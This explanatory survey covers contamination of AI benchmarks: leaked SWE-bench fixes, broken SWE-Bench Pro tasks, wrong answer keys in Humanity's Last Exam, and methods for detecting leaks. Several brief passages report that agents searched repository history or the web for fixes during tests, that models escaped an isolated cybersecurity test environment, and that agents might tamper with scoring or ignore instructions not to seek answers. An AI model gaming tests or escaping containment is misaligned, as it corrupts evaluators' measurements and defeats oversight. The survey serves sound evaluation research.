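OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data, and it stopped reporting them. The examples are convincing evidence that leaks occurred, but weaker evidence of how many points the leaks added, because OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks affected.

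Claude Mythos Preview later scored well above the ceiling, averaging 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified according to Anthropic's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. That is about 470 tasks, so the model must have solved at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones. Either information about many of them had leaked to the model, or it was good at guessing what the hidden tests required, or the auditors had wrongly judged some tasks impossible.

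Anthropic tried to estimate the effect of memorization on the scores. A language model compared each solution with the human fix and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorized the fix, based on signs such as identical comments in the code. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks and recalculated the scores. At a strict setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks on each of three SWE-bench variants, Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead was 13.1 points before any tasks were removed.

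This is fairly good evidence that memorized solutions do not explain most of the improvement, though Anthropic was testing its own product. Because the method looks for copied code, it could easily miss a model that has memorized only the name of a required function and writes the rest itself. On tasks with narrow tests, that name may be all the model needs to have memorized to pass.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its broken tasks

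In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, had released it in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. The average human fix changes 107 lines in four files. To reduce contamination, Scale chose public projects whose licenses discourage companies from using the code in commercial products, and bought private code from startups.

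To prevent unfair tests, Scale also had people rewrite each issue and add a list of requirements, with the names of any functions the tests would look for. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Some of the drop must come from losing useful guidance, but it also shows how much hidden requirements can lower a score. The additions also changed the ability being tested, because programmers often have to work out what a vague request means, and on SWE-Bench Pro somebody has already done most of that work.

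OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later, on July 8, 2026, a date given by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the withdrawal to broken tasks, which it estimates make up about 30% of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first marked 286 tasks as suspicious, and two reviews then checked them. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five software engineers examined each task, and this review found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, some of which may also be broken.

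The flaws do not all affect scores in the same direction:

- **Tests that are too strict** fail correct solutions and lower the score.
- **Incomplete instructions** leave out something the tests check, which also lowers it.
- **Misleading instructions** contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, in which the task asks for one space and the hidden test expects two. A model that does as it is told fails.
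- **Tests that check too little** pass incomplete solutions and raise the score. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the review by AI agents for 4.1%.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure both kinds of error. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. A language model decided which solutions were really correct, so these rates are uncertain too. If they applied equally to every model, then one that truly solved a share p of the tasks would get

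score = 0.76p + 0.085(1 − p).

The two errors cancel when p is about 26%. Weaker models score too high and stronger models score too low (a perfect model would score 76%), so the benchmark understates the differences between models.

Two published scores show that the rates cannot be the same for every model. GPT-4o scored 4.9%, below the 8.5% that the formula gives for a model that solves nothing, and the top score in OpenAI's account was 80.3%, above the supposed maximum. The engineers' audit implies a similar ceiling of about 75%, since 24.7% of the tasks, excluding those whose main problem was weak tests, have flaws that should mostly block a correct solution. The best models were therefore passing some tasks that the engineers considered broken.

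Some agents may have solved tasks by looking up the answer. A software project keeps a history of every change, and in the original test setup agents could read this history, including the later fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), documents agents that searched the history or the internet for existing fixes. CAIS responded by hiding the history and blocking access to GitHub. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions for the older benchmark. This kind of leak can happen even if the model didn't memorize the fix in training, because the agent finds it during the test.

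Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026, after finding that some models had copied fixes from the code repositories' history. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73 in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro part of the index, against 64 to 84 on the other parts. Artificial Analysis soon removed DeepSWE as well. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists neither benchmark in version 2.1 of the index.

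OpenAI had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 80.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That is a reason to check the audit, but the two-space test is still unfair, and Artificial Analysis had already rejected the benchmark for other reasons.

### How much of the rise was real?

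OpenAI reports that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It does not name the models, but the figures match published scores for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. The two results come from very different test setups.

| Score | Model | Limits on each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 23.3% | GPT-5, medium effort | 50 turns and $2 |
| 25.9% | GPT-5, high effort | 50 turns and $2 |
| 41.8% | GPT-5, high effort | No cost limit, apparently 250 turns |
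| 80.3% | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's own test setup |

Deng and colleagues report a limit of 50 turns for all their runs, but according to a note on the Scale Labs leaderboard, the limit was 250 for runs without a cost limit. Whichever is correct, more effort and looser limits raised GPT-5's score by about 18 points, almost a third of the 57-point rise, with no change to the model.

The other 39 points come from better models, better software around them, and probably some leaked answers. The software can make a large difference. CAIS measured 38.3% for GPT-5.4 mini in a plain command-line setup and 50.7% in Codex, while OpenAI had reported 54.4%. Developers' own figures can also be lower than CAIS's. Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and CAIS measured 56.7%.

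Comparing models from one company avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reports 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, a gain of 24.4 points. The screen for memorized solutions reduced that gain by at most 3.5 points, leaving about 21. The same screen would often have flagged solutions copied from the project's history, since they would match the human fix.

So most of the remaining rise probably came from models getting much better at writing code that passes these tests, though nobody has measured how much came from leaks and copying across all the models. The broken tasks may have hidden some of the progress, because a strong model loses more to unfair tests than it gains from lenient ones.

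### Humanity's Last Exam

Question-and-answer tests can also have wrong answer keys. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited specialists to write the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and few people can check the answers. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer in the key was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI partly confirmed the problem.

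A wrong answer key lowers the score of a model that answers correctly. It also raises the score of a model that makes the same mistake as the question's author or has seen the key. An unusually high score on a subject with many wrong keys is therefore a reason to suspect that the answers leaked.

Scores have still risen quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* by Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a top score of 8%. Claude Mythos Preview later reached 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, and Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gives 74.2% with tools. The first scores were low partly because the makers had removed questions that leading models of the time could answer. But much of the rise must reflect better models, since errors in the answer key and lucky guesses could not produce a gain of nearly 50 points without tools.

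The name "Humanity's Last Exam" implies a broader test of ability than its questions provide. Phan and colleagues, who created the exam, wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not on its own indicate an ability to do research.

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam. Its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones because its questions are different, so a model may score differently on the two versions even if its ability is the same.

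## How do models come to know the answers, and how much does it raise scores?

Some models reproduced SWE-bench fixes from their training data, and some agents found fixes in a project's history during the test. Answers can also reach a model in less obvious ways. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five routes and orders them by the safeguard that fails against each one, so a tester who has taken one precaution can see which routes it does not block.

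### Five routes to an answer

The most obvious leak is of the test items themselves, because some of the web text that developers gather for training contains a benchmark's questions and answers. Developers usually filter out passages that share a run of words with the test (13 words for GPT-3), but this filter fails if someone has paraphrased or translated the question. Angulo and colleagues recount that in 2023 Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on rephrased test items, and its scores rose to the level of GPT-4, then the leading model. Questions can't leak this way as long as they stay private.

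A model may have seen the answers to a private test if the questions were based on published sources. Suppose researchers use medical case reports to write a test that asks which gene caused each patient's disease. The reports are on the web, so they are probably in the training data, and a model can recall which gene went with which symptoms. This problem is common in medicine, law and computer security, where test writers usually need published evidence to establish the right answer. They can reduce it by writing questions that require a model to combine several sources.

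Other tests require a prediction about something that has since become known. A tester might present the evidence available in 2015 and ask which gene will turn out to cause a disease. If researchers identified the gene in 2018 and the training data runs to 2025, the model can recall the discovery instead of predicting it. Checking the question's sources doesn't reveal the problem, because they all date from before the discovery, and searching the training data for matching text finds nothing if the question is new. The tester needs questions that were still unresolved when the training data ended.

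Even a new question about a new subject can follow a familiar template. Models that do well on newly written school word problems often fail when a tester changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause, which suggests they learned the template more than the reasoning. Writing questions after the model's training doesn't solve this, because the template is still old. Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers choose a set of harmless changes in advance and report scores with and without them.

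This is the most debatable of the five, because students also get better at word problems by doing many of them. Angulo and colleagues reply that familiarity with school word problems is a fair way to get better at them, but that it undermines a claim about mathematical reasoning in general.

Finally, an agent can find the answer during the test, for example on a web page that contains the answer key. Neither changing the training data nor writing new questions can prevent this.

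A private test set therefore closes only the first route. The model can learn of the case reports, the later discovery and the familiar template from other texts, which the tester doesn't control. An agent may still find the answer to a private question in the question's source or in a file left in the test environment.

The list is meant to be complete. A model can get information either in training or during the test, and information from training can be about the item, the evidence behind it, the event that settled it, or the type of question. But Angulo and colleagues have not yet tested the list on a large set of documented leaks.

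### Training with and without exposure

A model might have answered a leaked question correctly anyway, so researchers measure the effect of a leak by training otherwise similar models with and without the leaked questions.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) studied machine translation with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They removed all test items from the training data and then added some back, varying the number of copies and the stage of training. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Exposure to the test sentences together with their translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points, 2.5 times the gain for the smaller model. This is a large gain in a field where researchers often compete over one or two points.

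If larger models gain more from the same leak, contamination favors them on a leaderboard even when every model has seen the test. But two model sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, and a later experiment found a less regular pattern.

That experiment is from *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh of *The Leaderboard Illusion*). It uses 2,048 tasks whose answers nobody could work out from the task alone. For example, a task might ask for a program that keeps all records with a value at or above a threshold, and offer 3, 5, 7 and 9 as possible thresholds. A private list determines which one is right. The model picks a threshold, and software inserts it into the program and checks the output. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, so it should score 25%.

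Singh tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, which have about 7 billion and 31 billion parameters, on database queries and on Python programs. For each combination of model and task type, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. One adapter's training data contained the answers to half of the tasks, and the other's contained the answers to the rest. Every task has one result with exposure to its answer and one without, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Exposure was heavy, with each answer appearing 32 times in each of two formats.

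Exposure raised the scores in all four combinations:

| Model | Database queries | Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.8% to 28.1% | 24.7% to 31.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.0% to 35.7% | 25.0% to 29.2% |

The larger model gained more on database queries and less on Python. The models had not simply memorized the exact wording of the tasks. Paraphrasing the tasks hardly changed the gains, which then ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points, and renaming the database columns or data fields still left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

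These gains are surprisingly small for answers that appeared 64 times. If a model remembers a share r of the answers and guesses the rest, then

score = r + 0.25(1 − r).

Gemma's score of 35.7% implies that it recalled about 14% of the answers, and Mistral's 28.1% implies about 4%. Recall may have been this low because Singh scaled the adapters down, by factors between 0.28 and 0.44. The experiment is strong evidence that exposure alone can raise a score, but the size of the gain depends on these settings, so it can't be used to correct scores on a real benchmark.

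### Training on rewritten questions

Real training data more often contains texts that resemble a test item than exact copies of it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines "semantic duplicates", texts that differ in wording from a test item but contain enough information to solve it. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data of Olmo 3 contains a differently written function that does the same job.

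Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The training data also contained word-for-word copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

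Whether all the duplicates count as contamination is debatable. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a programmer who learned it from a textbook would not be cheating. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore asked whether training on such texts improves programming or reasoning in general, or only raises the score on one benchmark.

Researchers split three benchmarks in half and trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on either exact copies or rewritten versions of the questions in one half. Then they tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Where they tried several kinds of rewriting, the table shows the one that gave the highest score on the trained half.

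| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Rewritten: trained half / other half | Related benchmark, before and after rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

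On MuSR, training Olmo 3 on rewritten questions raised its score by about 22 points even on the half it had not trained on, while its score on a related benchmark of detective puzzles barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning improvement on a benchmark without improvement on similar tasks. But the detective puzzles were a poor check, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them and a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. The training material also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and better solutions led to larger gains, so some of the improvement came from copying a good method.

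Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, by about 12 points, more than it raised the score on MBPP itself, so the gain looks like ordinary learning. Of the three benchmarks, only MuSR clearly shows a large gain from rewritten questions that does not carry over to other benchmarks.

In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to train models on a realistic proportion of duplicates. They had found that, for a typical MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were semantic duplicates, or about 4 texts in 10,000 overall. To match this rate on MuSR, they put four rewritten versions of each of 125 questions into a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, they compared each model's score on the other 125 questions with that of a copy trained on clean data. Olmo 3 7B scored 11.4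 points higher than its clean copy, Qwen3 8B 9.9 points higher and Qwen3.5 9B 11.4 points higher.

The duplication rate is less realistic than it sounds. It comes from simple programming exercises, which are common on the web, whereas the search had found no duplicates of MuSR questions. The duplicates made up 5% of the training set. Part of the exposed Olmo 3 copy's 11.4-point advantage arose because the clean copy's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models are better evidence, since their clean copies improved during training and the exposed copies still scored higher.

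### When exposure does little

Exposure to a test item usually raises scores less if the model sees only half of it. Kocyigit and colleagues found that the original sentences alone, or the translations alone, generally produced smaller and less consistent gains than both together. This makes sense if the model mainly learns which answer belongs to which question.

Training on texts about a similar subject did almost nothing to raise scores unless the texts taught the solution. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the texts most similar to MuSR questions, none of them duplicates, it scored between 65.3% and 68.6% on MuSR, compared with 66.0% before. The same treatment lowered its ZebraLogic score from 36.9% to 22.9%.

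Too much rewriting can also lower scores. The ZebraLogic score fell to about 28% when the practice puzzles were reordered, reworded and given different objects all at once, perhaps because they no longer resembled the test closely enough. Results on this benchmark are harder to interpret, though, because Olmo 3 had trained on many of the test puzzles before the experiment.

How long a model trains on the leaked material also affects its gain. After five passes, the exposed and clean copies of Olmo 3 were still indistinguishable on the MuSR questions outside the training set. The possible gain also shrinks as scores rise, since a model that answers 90% of a benchmark correctly can gain at most 10 points from a leak.

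### The Soofi S correction

A case from July 2026 shows that rephrased questions can mislead even a model's developers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) introduced Soofi S, a model from a government-funded German consortium. The first version of the report gave it a score of 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That was 9.6 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, and 10.1 points higher than Olmo 3 32B. The developers attributed the gain mainly to a late phase of training that emphasized reasoning.

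Soofi S's developers disclosed in a corrected version of their report that the model had trained on light rephrasings of GPQA Diamond questions. Its score had risen from 32.3% to 43.4%, or 22 more correct answers out of 198. The lower score would have put Soofi S slightly behind both Nemotron 3 Nano and Olmo 3 32B. The problem affected four benchmarks, and the developers withdrew the scores.

The first version had already mentioned that the late training phase included paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. These made up about 0.05% of that phase's material. Test questions can easily enter training data through such collections, because some benchmarks circulate without a clear division between training and test portions. By Angulo and colleagues' definition, the GPQA questions leaked by the most direct route, since keeping them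 private would have prevented the leak.

The leak also affected the report's "Capability Index", a composite of five scores: code, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, an English average and a German average. The index divides each score by the best model's score and averages the results. The best GPQA Diamond score among the main rivals was 50.0%, from Qwen3.5 35B-A3B. With that as the divisor, the leak raises the GPQA part of the index from 32.3 / 50 = 64.6% to 43.4 / 50 = 86.8%. Because GPQA is one of five equally weighted parts, this 22.2-point increase adds 4.4 points to the whole index.

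A rough calculation from the published scores gives Soofi S an index of about 95 and Ministral 3 14B, one of its closest rivals, about 90. With the lower GPQA score, Soofi S would have had about 91. One contaminated benchmark out of five turned a near tie into a lead of about 5 points. The real effect may have been larger, because this calculation leaves the English and German averages unchanged. We can't tell from the corrected averages, because the developers also removed other tests from them.

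A composite index with more benchmarks is less sensitive to a gain on any one of them, but the scores of the models it ranks are often closer together. On Artificial Analysis' index, an 11-point gain on HLE-Diamond would add 1.1 points, about as much as Claude Opus 5.5's lead in October 2026.

These leaks are known partly because Soofi S and Olmo 3 are both unusually open about their training data. Models with secret training data are not necessarily cleaner.

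### Answers found during a test

An agent may find answers in a project's history, or in a configuration file that the tester forgot to remove. With web access, it may find the whole benchmark online with its answers, even if the benchmark is newer than the agent's training data. Cutting off the network prevents this but makes the test unlike most real work. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from the environment that was supposed to isolate them.

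When a benchmark measures research skills, searching the web is part of the task, but copying from the answer key is still contamination. Angulo and colleagues also distinguish finding an answer from tampering with the scoring program. Isolating the agent helps keep it from finding answers, but preventing tampering requires a better-designed scoring program.

With this kind of leak, the same model can find a benchmark's answers in one run and not in another, perhaps because the second tester blocked network access. The benchmark's designers therefore can't guarantee in advance that later scores will be free of such leaks. Whoever publishes a score has to record what the agent could access and check the log of what it did. Telling the agent not to look for answers doesn't replace these checks, because the agent might not obey.

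### What developers and testers disclose

Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents (12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by outside evaluators) to find out how much of this information reaches readers. Two coders who had not helped design the study examined the first capability score in each document. They recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or omitted each of eight kinds of information. The published rates cover 38 documents, because both coders excluded the other three.

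| Information | Reported in full | Reported at least in part | Documents on which the coders agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 48% |
| Leak of the test item | 5% | 21% | 69% |
| Leak of the source | 0% | 11% | 79% |
| Knowledge of the later outcome | 8% | 16% | 83% |
| Familiar pattern | 8% | 11% | 79% |
| Answers found during the test | 5% | 38% | 55% |

An elicitation budget covers the test setup and the effort the tester allowed, such as the number of attempts. A document counted as a full report if it identified the software used to run the model and gave at least two other details. Nearly all the documents gave some of this information, so the 13% reflects incomplete reporting more than a complete lack of it. The rates for answers found during the test cover only the 21 documents in which the model could have reached outside information, and the 5% represents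 one document.

The coders often disagreed. Their agreement on the eight kinds of information, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 out of 1, with a median of 0.21. One coder who later repeated some of the work matched the earlier codes at 0.84. The two zeros, for leaks of the source and familiar patterns, are misleading. The coders gave the same code about 79% of the time, but chance alone would produce about that much agreement because nearly every code was "omitted".

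The 13% for elicitation budgets is much less reliable. The coders agreed on fewer than half of the documents, and one of the study's authors settled the disputed cases. Many of the disagreements about answers found during the test were over whether the question applied to a document.

No document addressed all five routes. This finding is less sensitive to the coders' disagreements, because after the disputes were settled, no document fully reported whether a test's source material might have leaked. The finding covers only the first score in each document, and a system card may report dozens of scores and describe its precautions more fully for a later one.

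## How can contamination be detected?

Because developers disclose little about possible leaks, outsiders often have to look for contamination themselves. They can search for traces of the test in the training data or in the model's behavior. This may show that the model saw the test, but not how much that raised its score. Or they can compare the model's scores on different questions to estimate how much it gained, although a gap between scores can have other causes.

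### Searching the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for word sequences from the test, as developers do when they filter the data. This is the only method that identifies which documents contain the leaked items. If the search finds a question together with its answer, the item was certainly in the training data.

Some matches are harmless. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search will find them in almost any large training set, even one that contains no SQuAD questions. Searching for shorter runs of text produces more chance matches, while searching for longer runs misses questions with small changes. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that developers have used different lengths, so their results are not directly comparable. Like the developers' filters, the search misses reworded and translated questions. Outsiders can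 rarely use it because most developers keep their training data secret.

### Min-K% Prob

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An auditor who can see these probabilities can check whether the model predicts a test question suspiciously well. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a popular method called Min-K% Prob. It assumes that a new text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which used the method to check its own test questions, gives the formula as

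Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and N is the number of those tokens.

Suppose a question has ten tokens and K is 20, so that only the two least probable tokens count. If the model gave them probabilities of 5% and 2%, the score is the average of their natural logarithms, −3.00 and −3.91, which is −3.45. If it gave them 40% and 30%, the score is −1.06. The higher score is more suspicious, and the auditor has to choose a threshold for flagging a question.

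*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a new text made of common words can also score high. Min-K%++, a later version of the method, adjusts for how predictable each position is, but it needs the probabilities of every token in the model's vocabulary, which aren't available for closed models.

Researchers often measure detectors such as Min-K% by their AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 50%. Early results looked good partly because of WikiMIA, a test set that compares Wikipedia articles about events from before and after the end of a model's training. The two groups differ in topic as well as in whether the model saw them. Braun cites a study in which a program told them apart well without consulting the model. In another study, which took training texts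 and new texts from the same collection, these detectors did barely better than guessing. A high Min-K% score for a question is therefore only a reason to suspect contamination. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a newer detector of the same type, still uses WikiMIA as one of its two test sets.

### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for traces of a whole benchmark file instead of single questions. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than a random one. Training on the file may teach a model which question follows which, and so raise the probability it assigns to the published order.

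The auditor calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions many times and repeats the calculation. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

If the published order is more probable than all 999 random shuffles, p = (0 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1 in 1,000. If 49 of the shuffles are more probable, p is 5%. A p-value of 1 in 1,000 means that if the model had never seen the file, the published order would come first by luck in one of 1,000 such tests, not that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model never saw the file.

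With 999 shuffles the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 1,000, however strong the evidence. Oren and colleagues therefore added a version that divides the file into 50 groups of neighboring questions and shuffles each group separately. A statistical test then checks whether, across the groups, the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to the average shuffle.

To see how many copies of a test set the test needs to detect contamination, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times but missed all three that appeared only once. For one of the detected sets, with 1,000 questions and ten copies, the p-value was about 2 in 100 billion. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

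Oren and colleagues then checked four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The most suspicious result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. With about 30 comparisons, at least one p-value would be that low by luck 3% of the time.

The order test gives false alarms when the published order is not arbitrary, for example when similar questions are next to each other. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of the tests that make up MMLU. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to several models with 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all but one. XQuAD, one of the benchmarks it flagged, has several questions about each passage. If the file lists those questions together, a model could assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders without having been trained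 on it.

The p-value reflects how unlikely the result would be by chance, which depends on the number of questions and copies. Even a p-value of 2 in 100 billion doesn't measure how much the model's score rose. The model might have learned the questions' published order from a file that contained no answers, or it might have been able to answer them anyway. Braun cites research that found models can memorize test items without using them to answer. Another model might have gained ten points by training on reworded questions scattered across the web, yet show no trace of the published order.

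### Asking the model to recite

Many auditors can see only a model's text output. They can give the model the name of a benchmark and the beginning of a question and ask for the rest, much as OpenAI did with SWE-bench tasks. If the model reproduces a long passage with details that nobody could guess, the item was almost certainly in its training data. Some benchmark designers prepare for such tests by adding a "canary", a unique string of characters, to their files. If a model can complete the string, its training data included the string, most likely from those files.

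For multiple-choice questions, an auditor can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. A match suggests memorization because, unlike the right answer, the exact wording of a wrong option usually can't be worked out from the question.

A model's failure to recite test questions is much weaker evidence that it never saw them in training. Developers can train a model not to reproduce copyrighted or private text, and a model may have memorized the answer to a question but not the question's wording.

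### Scores before and after a cutoff

Test questions published after a model's training data ended could not have been in that data. If the model does much better on older questions, the reason may be contamination, or the newer questions may be harder.

A second model with a later cutoff helps to separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty. Suppose model A's training data ends in 2024, and it scores 70% on contest problems from 2023 and 50% on problems from 2025. Model B's data runs to 2026, and it scores 72% and 68%. If the 2025 problems were much harder, B's score should have dropped sharply too. It dropped by only 4 points, so 16 points of A's 20-point drop need another explanation. Exposure is likely, but B might also be better at the kind of problem that became common in 2025. A new question may also follow a familiar template.

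### GSM1k, a newly written twin

A new test that closely matches the old one avoids much of this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI made such a test in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They commissioned more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, and did not publish them. According to Braun, they matched the two sets on the share of people who could solve the problems, the number of solution steps, and the size of the answers.

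Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which is evidence that memorization was part of the cause. But the best models of the time showed little or no drop, and all the models could solve many problems they had never seen. With test sets of this size, a difference of up to about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

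A well-matched twin benchmark gives the most direct estimate of score inflation, because the drop in score from the original to the twin is already in percentage points. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the two match, and most benchmarks have no twin.

In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) try to estimate, without using a twin, how much contamination inflates the probability of each answer. They train several copies of a model on the same contaminated data in different orders. The probability of a memorized answer tends to vary more across the copies than the probability of an answer to an easy question. If one copy gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the standard deviation across copies is 0.2, the method multiplies 90% by 1 − 2 × 0.2 and gets 54%. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method.

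### GSM-Symbolic and altered questions

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. A tester can change "Anna has 12 pencils" to "Omar has 17 pencils", for example, or add an irrelevant remark that three of the pencils are red. A model that solves the original by reasoning should also solve the altered version.

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 variants of each. The 25 models they tested generally scored lower on the variants than on the originals. In a separate experiment, adding an irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

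Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the first experiment with 20 of the models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They used a statistical method that treats the 50 variants of a problem as related, and found a significant change in only eight models. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and after they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the variants when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. There were only two models for which Długosz and colleagues saw no explanation other than learned patterns.

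This is a good reason to doubt the general conclusion about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A score of 80% on 100 original problems has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the comparison could miss a modest drop. Długosz and colleagues also did not repeat the experiment with irrelevant clauses.

Newer models handle irrelevant material much better. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 problems and tested four models, none of which is among the leading models of late 2026. The scores for altered problems give larger changes more weight.

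| Model | Original problems | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4 mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 72.9% |

Only GPT-4o mini's score dropped sharply when the problems contained irrelevant sentences. These results don't rule out contamination in the other models, because Golsefid kept the original numbers and answers, so a model that had memorized an answer could still have given it. In another part of the experiment, Golsefid gave some problems an impossible premise. The first three models in the table recognized this only 7% to 8% of the time and usually calculated an answer anyway.

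The GSM-Symbolic variants have themselves been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends generating new variants for this reason.

### How detectors perform in realistic audits

Researchers usually test new detectors on large collections of text and simple models. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three leading detectors in conditions closer to a real audit, using small benchmarks and models that had gone through several stages of training. All three detectors combine token probabilities over a whole dataset.

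- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares the suspected questions with similar questions that the model has not seen, and tests whether the model predicts the suspected ones better.
- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** is for cases where no unseen questions are available. A second language model writes substitutes.
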